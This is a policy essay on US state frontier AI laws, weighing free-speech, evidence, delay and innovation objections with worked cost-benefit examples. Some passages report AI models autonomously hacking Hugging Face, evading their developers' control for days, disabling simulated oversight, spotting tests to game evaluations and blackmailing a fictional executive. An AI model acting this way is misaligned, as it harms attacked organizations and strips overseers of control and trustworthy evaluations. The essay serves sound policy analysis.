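The state has a good argument that SB 53 is different from those laws. Both of them pushed companies to judge other people's speech, and the court worried that the state was indirectly pressuring companies to censor it. SB 53 is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds and describe them in their own words. Companies have long had to report the dangers of drugs and chemicals to regulators, and a test of whether a model can break into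 a computer network is much more like those reports than like a definition of hate speech.

This answer is stronger for some duties than for others. Release dates, intended uses and the date of an incident are plain facts, so a challenge to a duty to disclose them would probably fail. Summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, especially if a model's main danger is the information it gives people, such as advice on making a virus. California could reduce the legal risk by asking for test results and the safeguards in use, but not for general judgments about whether a model is safe.

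Waiting for Congress would not solve this problem. The First Amendment applies to federal laws too, and the FRONTIER Act would require many of the same disclosures. A ruling that states can't make developers publish their risk assessments would leave the federal requirement vulnerable to the same challenge.

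## The objection that the evidence of risk is too thin

Many critics of frontier AI laws argue that a state should show a danger is real before making companies spend money to prevent it. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) makes this case most fully. Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued that governments should write new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought the discussion of that risk was still mostly hypothetical.

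Casado could point to false alarms. Many people had considered OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a single meaningful example.

The objection that the evidence is too thin came more from investors, academics and members of Congress than from OpenAI, whose letter against SB 1047 did not rely on it. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, noted that the company wanted to leave the issue to Congress and had not criticized a single provision (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat,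 and several colleagues told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

### Three versions of the claim

Casado's version is that the harms are speculative. How convincing this is depends on what counts as marginal risk. AI researchers who use the term usually mean any danger that AI adds compared with tools such as search engines. Casado means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, which is a much higher bar. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 0.1 percent without AI and 0.15 percent with it. The researchers would calculate the marginal risk like this:

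(0.0015 − 0.001) × 1,000,000 = 500 expected deaths a year

Under Casado's definition, AI might have added no marginal risk, because biological attacks are not a new kind of danger. The researchers' definition is more sensible, since 500 extra deaths matter whether or not the weapon is new.

A second version of the objection is that nobody can measure the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. They are right that such numbers are mostly guesses, including the ones in the example above. But a state doesn't need a probability to require a company to report the theft of its model, though it needs one much more for a rule like the FRONTIER Act's safety test, which weighs a model's benefits against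 its catastrophic risk.

The third version is that the danger lies in how people use models, not in the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who cofounded Google's main deep learning team, compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued for regulating the products instead of the motor. Andreessen Horowitz takes the same position in *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast episode with Casado. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm proposes that agencies first work out how existing laws apply to AI and that legislators then fill any gaps.

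This argument has some appeal, because the same answer about viruses can help a medical student or a terrorist, and making a biological weapon is already a crime. But criminal law mostly works after the harm is done and does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, whereas the developer can add safeguards beforehand. The argument also depends on there being a harmful user, and nobody is known to have told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face.

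Regulating how AI is used works better where an attacker needs physical materials. California's AB 1864, which OpenAI endorsed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), would make companies that manufacture DNA to order follow federal screening standards. Screening would protect people even if the attacker used a foreign model that no state can regulate. That is a good reason to pass such a law alongside rules for developers, but the law would do nothing about a model that breaks into computers by itself.

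### What Newsom's veto asked for

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and insisted that companies must adopt safety protocols. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." A trajectory analysis is a kind of forecast, so he was asking for evidence of where the technology was heading, not evidence that it had already caused harm. Casper and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they count him among those who opposed the bill because nobody had yet observed the risks it addressed.

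In much of his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. This is close to the argument for regulating uses, and it doesn't fit the dangers the bill addressed very well. Someone who wants to build a weapon can ask for help in an ordinary chat window, while a system that schedules hospital appointments works in a sensitive setting but is unlikely to help anyone make a virus.

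The message is also somewhat inconsistent. Newsom praised work on "demonstrable risks" and bills about "specific, known risks," yet he also wanted to act before the first catastrophe. These positions are compatible only if a laboratory test is enough to demonstrate a risk. In a statement on the California State Senate's website, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, could not reconcile the veto with Newsom's demand for safety protocols, since the bill would mainly have required companies to adopt and follow them. That criticism is fair, although SB 1047 also prohibited unsafe releases, and such a rule needs stronger evidence than a requirement to have a plan.

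### The 2025 California report

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto argue that evidence of risk includes much more than harm that has already happened (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, final report). Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would kill many people. The experts would also consider simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

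They drew lessons from tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which knew more about the dangers of their products than the public did. They argued that outsiders need a way to check what an industry tells them, but did not accuse AI companies of having the same motives. They also described cases where rules supported both innovation and public trust, such as seat belts and building codes.

Following an earlier international assessment, the experts sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. They considered the evidence clear for scams, sexual abuse images, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations, and unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53 is about the second group, so California's legislators chose to regulate the dangers with the weaker evidence, which gave their critics a reasonable point in 2025. But these dangers could also kill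 the most people, and companies hold much of the relevant information about them.

The evidence had improved since the veto, mostly because of the companies' own tests. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with major cyberattacks.

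Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. Because the evidence was inconclusive, they also recommended policies that would produce more, including public disclosure, outside testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They did not endorse a particular bill.

### How much proof should a law need?

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead it, had earlier seemed to be on the other side of this debate. Five days before the veto, they and 15 other researchers published a statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It called for "a high evidentiary standard" for any "highly committal policy" and warned that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

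Casper and colleagues replied that a high standard of proof favors doing nothing, because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court, so some evidence will never exist unless the law requires it. A good record can also mislead people, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

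The critics also pointed out that five of the 17 signatories had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. Li, for example, had cofounded the AI startup World Labs. The signatories later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues propose different standards of proof for different rules. A substantive rule limits what developers can do, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. A process rule governs how they do it and often makes them document it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which costs less and helps produce the missing evidence.

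SB 53 is mostly a process rule, and the two sides agree about much of it. The 2024 statement also recommended transparency requirements and incident reporting, and suggested a registry of capable models. Its high standard of evidence applies to "highly committal" policies, which would probably include SB 1047's rule against unsafe releases but not a duty to publish a safety plan.

But the signatories never specified what evidence would be enough. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments with policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared this to the "if-then" commitments in companies' safety policies. It is a good idea, because people who disagree about whether an AI model will ever attack a company on its own could still agree in advance on what to do if one did. However, the 2024 statement did not match any specific development with a response,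 so nobody can check whether the attacks of 2026 met its standard.

The critics expect process rules to produce evidence, but a badly written rule may not. In California's view, SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A state that justifies a law by the information it will produce should make sure the law requires the right information.

### What the evidence shows now

The strength of the evidence varies widely among the dangers that state laws list. For some, a model has already caused this kind of harm outside a test. For others, models have only passed tests of an important part of the task. For the rest, the risk is inferred from what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

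| Danger listed in the laws | Main evidence by December 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Models beat most experts on some laboratory questions, and one study found substantial help on related tasks | Measured capability |
| Chemical weapons | Models can provide relevant instructions, but researchers have tested this less | Some measured capability |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4 could help users look for nuclear-grade uranium | Mostly inference |
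| Cyberattack without human oversight | Models attacked Hugging Face and other organizations | Observed harm |
| Murder, theft and similar crimes without human oversight | Models took private data and login credentials, which may or may not count as theft; no known violence | Mostly inference |
| Evading a developer's or user's control | Models escaped from test environments, and their developers regained control | Observed harm; permanent escape is inference |

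None of these events came close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They still count as evidence, because a model that can break into one company without help could use many of the same methods against a more important target.

The evidence has changed most on hacking. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published before December 2025. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and hackers linked to governments were already using AI, but mostly to speed up familiar kinds of attack. It was hard to tell whether AI had increased the number of attacks or defenders had just become better at detecting them.

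After the incidents of 2026, there is little doubt that a model can attack an outside organization without a human hacker, so it is no longer accurate to call this risk speculative. The incidents do not establish how much damage such attacks could do. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for its tests, so its public products may be less dangerous. Defenders can also use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does.

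For biological weapons, there is good evidence about what models know but much weaker evidence about what people could do with that knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model, from 2025, did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers have run "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that the model helped substantially. The participants did harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, because a realistic experiment could break the law or teach people something dangerous.

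An attacker has to succeed at every step. Suppose that 20 percent of would-be attackers could work out a method, 1 percent of those could get the materials, and 5 percent of those could do the laboratory work:

0.20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If AI raises the first figure to 80 percent, the total rises to 4 in 10,000. If it also coaches people through the laboratory work and raises the last figure from 5 to 20 percent, the total rises to 16 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show why experts can accept the same test results and still disagree about the danger. They disagree about whether AI helps with the later steps, and even if it does, materials may remain a serious obstacle.

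**Loss of control.** In a February 2026 report, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape control permanently. They found early signs of those abilities, however, and models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. Bengio, who chairs the report, told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year." Models have since evaded their developers' controls outside the laboratory, for days in OpenAI's case. This is good evidence that developers can lose control of a model temporarily, but weaker evidence that they could lose it permanently, because the model would have to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

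Some of the new evidence supports Newsom's complaint about targeting. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of specialized biological AI tools in which 23 percent of the best performers had high potential for misuse. Most of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 percent of 375 such tools had any safeguards. The state laws generally don't cover these tools.

Legislators passed SB 53 in 2025, before the attacks of 2026, on the basis of laboratory results and the companies' own warnings. That evidence was enough to justify making large companies publish their plans and report serious incidents. The evidence for SB 1047's rule on releases had been weaker a year earlier, when the companies' tests had found less. Today the evidence supports much stronger rules on hacking and containment, but an expensive restriction based only on the danger of nuclear weapons would still be hard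 to defend.

### When models recognize a test

Much of this evidence comes from tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A model might therefore behave well in a test only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

This supports the claim that risk is hard to measure, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low. A model that writes working code to break into a server has that ability, whether or not it knows it is being tested. If it fails, the testers may not know whether it lacked the ability or held back. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it doesn't.

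Tests of how a model chooses to behave can overstate or understate the risk. A model that blackmails an imaginary executive may be treating the situation as fiction, and one that refuses may only be pretending to behave well. Incidents outside the laboratory avoid part of this problem because the victims are real. But they are rare and messy, so a regulator needs good records to learn much from them. This makes incident reporting and monitoring models during ordinary use more valuable.

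### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI moved from opposing state laws to asking for stricter ones in about a year. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane warned against creating an AI version of California's environmental review law, which critics blame for holding up construction, but he did not argue that the dangers were imaginary.

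By July 15, 2026, OpenAI was praising the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the process "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. But he warned of "policy creep" and wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it.

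In August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web. On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. One of them, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations and is close to the kind of state involvement he had warned about in July. He said OpenAI still preferred federal assessments but California could act in the meantime. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without mentioning that it had lobbied against the bill.

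CalMatters reported that by September 18, Newsom had signed two laws that year on registering outside evaluators and setting standards for them. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, so OpenAI's endorsements committed it to less than its language about urgency might suggest.

Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some of the bills to "the recent jump in capabilities." This concedes the point about evidence more directly than the company's earlier praise for state laws did. Other developers had been less opposed to begin with. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it supported SB 53 the next year.

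### What the companies stand to gain

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a less flattering explanation from Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared. He suggested that strict rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because a startup would find it harder to pay for monitoring and safety staff. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. Kimura added that the rules might be necessary anyway. He is not neutral either, since his company specializes in AI control systems.

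The moat theory does not fit SB 53 very well, since smaller companies are exempt from its heavier duties. Lehane also wanted national safety rules to exempt startups. OpenAI has a more obvious interest in a law that makes its large rivals bear the same costs it does, so that they can't gain an advantage by doing less. It had already expanded its monitoring and said publicly, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also had good reason to look responsible to regulators and investors.

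Opponents of the laws have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that might one day face these rules. At a conference in December 2024, Casado acknowledged that he had a bias as a venture capitalist (Fortune, 2024). He said he should have a voice in the debate but should not drive it the way he had with SB 1047.

A company's warnings about its own products can be advertising, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Legislators should therefore give more weight to evidence that does not come only from a developer. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of this kind, since the victim announced it before OpenAI did.

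## The objection that waiting would give better rules

Someone can accept that frontier AI is dangerous and still want states to wait before regulating it. Legislators will know more in two years, so a law they write then should fit the danger better, while a bad law from 2025 could be hard to repeal. TechNet made this kind of argument in Illinois when it complained that nobody had yet written standards for AI audits.

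### Too early or too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905 hardly anyone could have predicted what cars would do to cities, and by 1960 many cities could not function without them.

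Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle which mistake is worse.

Rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the internet to warn that policymakers' early choices can limit what their successors can do. They see this as a reason to make early design choices carefully, but an opponent of early laws could use the same point to argue for waiting. For example, the 10^26 threshold has remained in use even though the government rescinded the executive order it came from.

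### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that delay has a value of its own when a decision can't be undone and better information is expected. Suppose a government can build a dam worth $60 million that would flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $100 million, and a survey will show which within a year.

Build now: 60 − (0.5 × 100) = $10 million

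Building now looks worthwhile. But if the government waits, it loses only $5 million worth of electricity, and it can then build the dam only if the valley is worth nothing:

Wait a year: 0.5 × (60 − 5) = $27.5 million

Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument, because they disagree about which decision is hard to reverse, like building the dam. Opponents of early laws think it is passing a law, since officials, auditors and law firms will come to depend on it, while supporters think it is releasing a dangerous model. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) goes further and treats research itself as irreversible in its model of technology regulation, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

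The supporters have the better argument about which mistakes can be undone, because California's legislature can repeal SB 53 in a single session, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. This mainly supports restrictive rules, however, since a disclosure law like SB 53 would not by itself stop a company from publishing the weights.

### Two economic models

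Economists have applied similar reasoning to how quickly people should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. People learn about the danger simply because time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely. An industry should switch when:

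gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The last term is the total future loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

In the paper's main example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent. Their product is 0.5 percent, so if being stuck would cost an industry $100 billion, the industry should wait to adopt AI until the gain would exceed $500 million a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, so the required gain falls too.

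In this example, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Faster growth leads to slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also matters less when the technology's later benefits are large.

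Private companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is for the government to keep AI out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. The economists prove that some policy of this kind is better than leaving companies alone.

At least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so the timetable is not a practical guide. The assumption about learning is also doubtful. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that some harms appear only when people use AI widely, so a society that delays adoption learns nothing about them.

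Suppose AI brings $1 billion in benefits per period but has a 30 percent chance of also doing $4 billion in damage. Adopting it for one period has an expected value of:

1 − (0.3 × 4) = −$0.2 billion

Under Gans's assumptions, full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then stop using it, they keep it only in the 70 percent of cases where it is safe, which adds $0.7 billion in the second period. Adoption is therefore worth $0.5 billion overall, despite an expected loss in the first period.

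The results change if adoption can't be undone or if laboratory tests can reveal the harm. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning more.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In a laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

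Gans was mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and ordinary cyber threats. Learning through use is a very dangerous way to find out whether a model can help someone release a virus, because the first clear signal might be an epidemic. It is less dangerous for hacking. Regulators learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage, but nobody could have known beforehand that it wouldn't do more.

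Neither model gives much support for delaying state regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend waiting to adopt the technology, and a government would have to regulate early to make companies wait. Gans's model is more useful to opponents of early restrictions, but even he wants governments to prepare. In a 2024 commentary, he calls for continual research on harms and for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. His paper also discusses a proposal for private regulators that governments license, which resembles California's plan for independent verification organizations.

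### When does acting now pay?

A legislature has to decide whether to adopt a particular rule now or wait and see. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. It has two periods and five quantities:

- C is what the rule costs per period
- p is the probability that the technology is dangerous
- D is the damage a dangerous technology does per period
- r is the share of that damage the rule prevents
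- s is the probability that a needless rule survives into the second period

Everyone learns the truth before the second period. If the technology is dangerous, a state that waited then adopts the rule immediately.

In the first period, acting now costs C and brings an expected benefit of p × r × D. In the second, a dangerous technology leads to the same result either way, because both the early state and the late one have the rule. If the technology is harmless, the early state may still have a needless rule, which costs it (1 − p) × s × C on average. Acting now therefore pays if:

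p × r × D > C × [1 + (1 − p) × s]

Suppose p is 5 percent, r is 20 percent, s is 50 percent and D is $1 billion. The expected benefit is then $10 million. A rule that costs $5 million per period passes, because it needs a benefit of more than $7.4 million. A rule that costs $500 million needs a benefit of about $740 million, so it passes only if the damage would be more than about $74 billion per period.

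The $5 million rule passes even if the state has no chance of repealing it before the second period ends, because the required benefit rises only to $9.75 million. Over a longer time, s matters much more. If a needless rule has a 90 percent chance of surviving each further period, with no end date, the $5 million rule needs almost $48 million in benefits and fails badly. If that chance is 50 percent, it needs only $9.75 million. The objection is therefore most convincing when a rule is expensive or very hard to repeal.

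The example is too generous to waiting in one respect, because states can't adopt a good rule immediately. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it took 15 months for SB 53 to take effect. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, California still has the same narrow definition of a reportable incident. Suppose a state that waited has a 50 percent chance of not having the rule in the second period when it needs it. Acting early then brings another $4.9 million in expected benefits:

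0.05 × 0.5 × ($200 million − $5 million) = $4.9 million

### What if waiting teaches nothing?

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If nobody learns anything, a state faces the same choice in the second period as in the first, and delay only postpones the benefits of a good rule. Acting now is then worthwhile if it costs less than the expected benefit of $10 million.

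A rule may also produce the missing information. Suppose a reporting rule costs $12 million per period and is the only way to find out whether the technology is dangerous. The rule loses $2 million on average in the first period. In the second, there is a 5 percent chance that the state knows it needs the rule and gains $188 million from keeping it, which is worth $9.4 million on average. The risk of being left with a needless rule costs $5.7 million. Overall, the state gains $1.7 million on average, whereas it would gain nothing by waiting. This is Gans's argument for early adoption, applied to a rule instead of a technology.

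| What happens before the second period | Highest cost per period at which acting now pays |
|---|---|
| Everyone learns the truth anyway | $6.8 million |
| Nobody learns anything | $10 million |
| Only the rule reveals the truth | $13.1 million |

The actual situation combines the first and third rows. Academic research and federal testing continue without any state law, and companies have voluntarily disclosed several incidents. But regulators probably won't receive regular summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of models unless a law requires them. California's yearly summaries of incident reports start in January 2027, and the text of SB 53 in AGORA also requires the state's attorney general to begin summarizing employees' reports.

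This gives other states a better reason to wait than California had. Ohio's legislators, for example, can read California's summaries without passing their own law. Copying SB 53 would also give Ohio less protection than it gave California, because the large developers already have to publish frameworks. In the example, r would be close to zero. A fourth or fifth state should therefore pass a frontier law mainly if the law adds something, such as a better definition of an incident, or if the state wants the power to enforce the rules itself.

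Waiting for audit standards is less promising, because few people will write standards for audits that no law requires. Illinois found a sensible compromise. Latham & Watkins note that its audit requirement starts a year after the rest of the law, which gives the industry about 18 months from the bill's signing to develop standards. Legislators can also change the requirement before any company pays for an audit.

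### Colorado replaces its AI law

New York legislators replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act within about three months of Governor Hochul's signature, which suggests that s can be low. But Hochul had negotiated the changes before she signed, so the episode provides little evidence about whether legislators will repeal a law after they learn that it is unnecessary.

Colorado is a more useful test. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, which dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses to assess the systems' impact every year.

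Polis warned from the start that the law created a "complex compliance regime," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and he asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes during the regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they only delayed the law until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

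On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four claims:

- The law violated the First Amendment by making xAI change what its model Grok says and disclose how it deals with bias.
- It regulated activity that took place entirely outside Colorado.
- Its key terms were too vague.
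- It denied equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

Two weeks later, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. This was the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). Trump's December 2025 executive order had singled out only Colorado's law, which helps explain why the department chose it, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

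On April 27, the court approved an agreement between xAI and the state that put enforcement on hold. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, which passed 57 to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other. Polis signed it on May 14, and the law he had signed two years earlier never took effect.

The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. From January 1, 2027, businesses must instead tell people when AI will play a significant part in such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain it within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let a human reconsider it. The new law also removes an exemption for small businesses, so it is not lighter for everyone, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

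The lawsuit may not be over. The agreement also covers the replacement law, and xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules to ask for an order blocking it. The attorney general can't enforce the law until two weeks after the court rules on that request, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The state had still not finished the rules in late October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that businesses would have very little time to prepare, and in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) it asked for at least a year after the final rules come out.

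### How hard is it to repeal a bad law?

Colorado's experience is good evidence that a state can get rid of an unpopular AI law, but Colorado needed two years and several attempts. The delay also cost some companies money, because they had built compliance programs around the yearly assessments in a law that never applied to them.

The replacement of the 2024 act is much weaker evidence that states repeal *needless* laws. The act never took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have reduced discrimination. Legislators replaced it under pressure from businesses, a lawsuit and the federal government. The same pressure could remove a useful law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks it did. According to Broadband Breakfast, the group said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

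New York and Colorado also changed their laws before companies had to follow them for long. Repeal is usually harder later, when some groups benefit from a law and businesses have already paid to comply. California's Environmental Quality Act, which OpenAI's Chris Lehane used as a warning, dates from 1970. People used it for decades to delay housing, and legislators did not exempt most new urban housing until 2025.

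The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 shows how a number in a statute can become outdated. It let investigators get emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant, at a time when few people stored email for that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The 10^26 threshold could also become outdated if legislators are too busy with other things to raise it.

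Large AI developers can get legislators' attention more easily than people with old emails can, which probably makes s lower for frontier laws than for most laws, at least while the developers oppose them. But OpenAI now supports SB 53, and the companies that audit developers in Illinois will have a financial reason to defend the audits. The 50 percent value for s is a guess, and it could easily be too low for a law that has been in force for ten years.

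### Expiry dates and required reviews

Legislators can lower s by giving a law an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. But a useful law can expire too. In the two-period example, an expiry date saves $2.4 million on average by ending the $5 million rule when it is needless. There is a 5 percent chance that the state will need the rule, and if legislators then fail to renew it, the state loses $195 million. An expiry date therefore does more harm than good if legislators would fail to renew a useful rule more than about 24 percent of the time.

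Congress can let a law lapse even when both parties widely support it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had such support and protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks with the government. It expired on September 30, 2025, because Congress was stuck in a budget dispute. Congress revived it temporarily about six weeks later.

Expiry dates make the most sense for expensive restrictions. California's proposed cap on computing power for AI research is a good candidate, because it could cost companies a great deal and the right level will change quickly. The FRONTIER Act already puts expiry dates on its emergency orders. Expiry dates are poorly suited to incident reporting, which is cheap and produces information that is most useful when it covers many years.

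Federal preemption should also have an expiry date, as it did in the June draft of the federal bill. A federal limit on state laws is itself an early rule that could be a mistake, and it would stop the states from correcting that mistake. People who want states to wait because nobody knows enough yet should be just as reluctant to let Congress block state laws permanently.

An expiry date can make a law stricter over time. Colorado's new law gives businesses 60 days to fix most violations before the attorney general can sue, but that right ends on January 1, 2030. Businesses will then face a stricter law unless they persuade legislators to renew it.

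Required reviews are a milder alternative, with no risk that a useful law will lapse by accident. California's yearly review is too narrow because it covers only the definitions. The Department of Technology doesn't have to assess whether the frameworks are specific enough or whether the state receives the right incident reports. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

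Neither state's legislature has to respond to the recommendations. Legislators could fix this by requiring themselves to hold a vote within a few months of each report. They could also let an agency raise the compute threshold by regulation, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that an outdated number doesn't stay in force just because nobody has time to change it.

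## The objection that the laws slow innovation

A frontier AI law could slow innovation by costing developers money they would otherwise spend on research, delaying new models, driving companies or products out of a state, or burdening small firms and developers of open-weight models. California's SB 53 is the only such law in force, so the direct evidence covers eleven months in one state.

### The cost of complying

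Compliance costs would noticeably slow research only if they took up a meaningful share of a developer's budget. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that many state AI bills, including those in California and New York, required complex and costly procedures.

There seems to be no detailed public estimate for SB 53. For New York's RAISE Act, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The version they read included outside audits, which the final law does not. At a generous $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to:

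2,810 × $200 = $562,000

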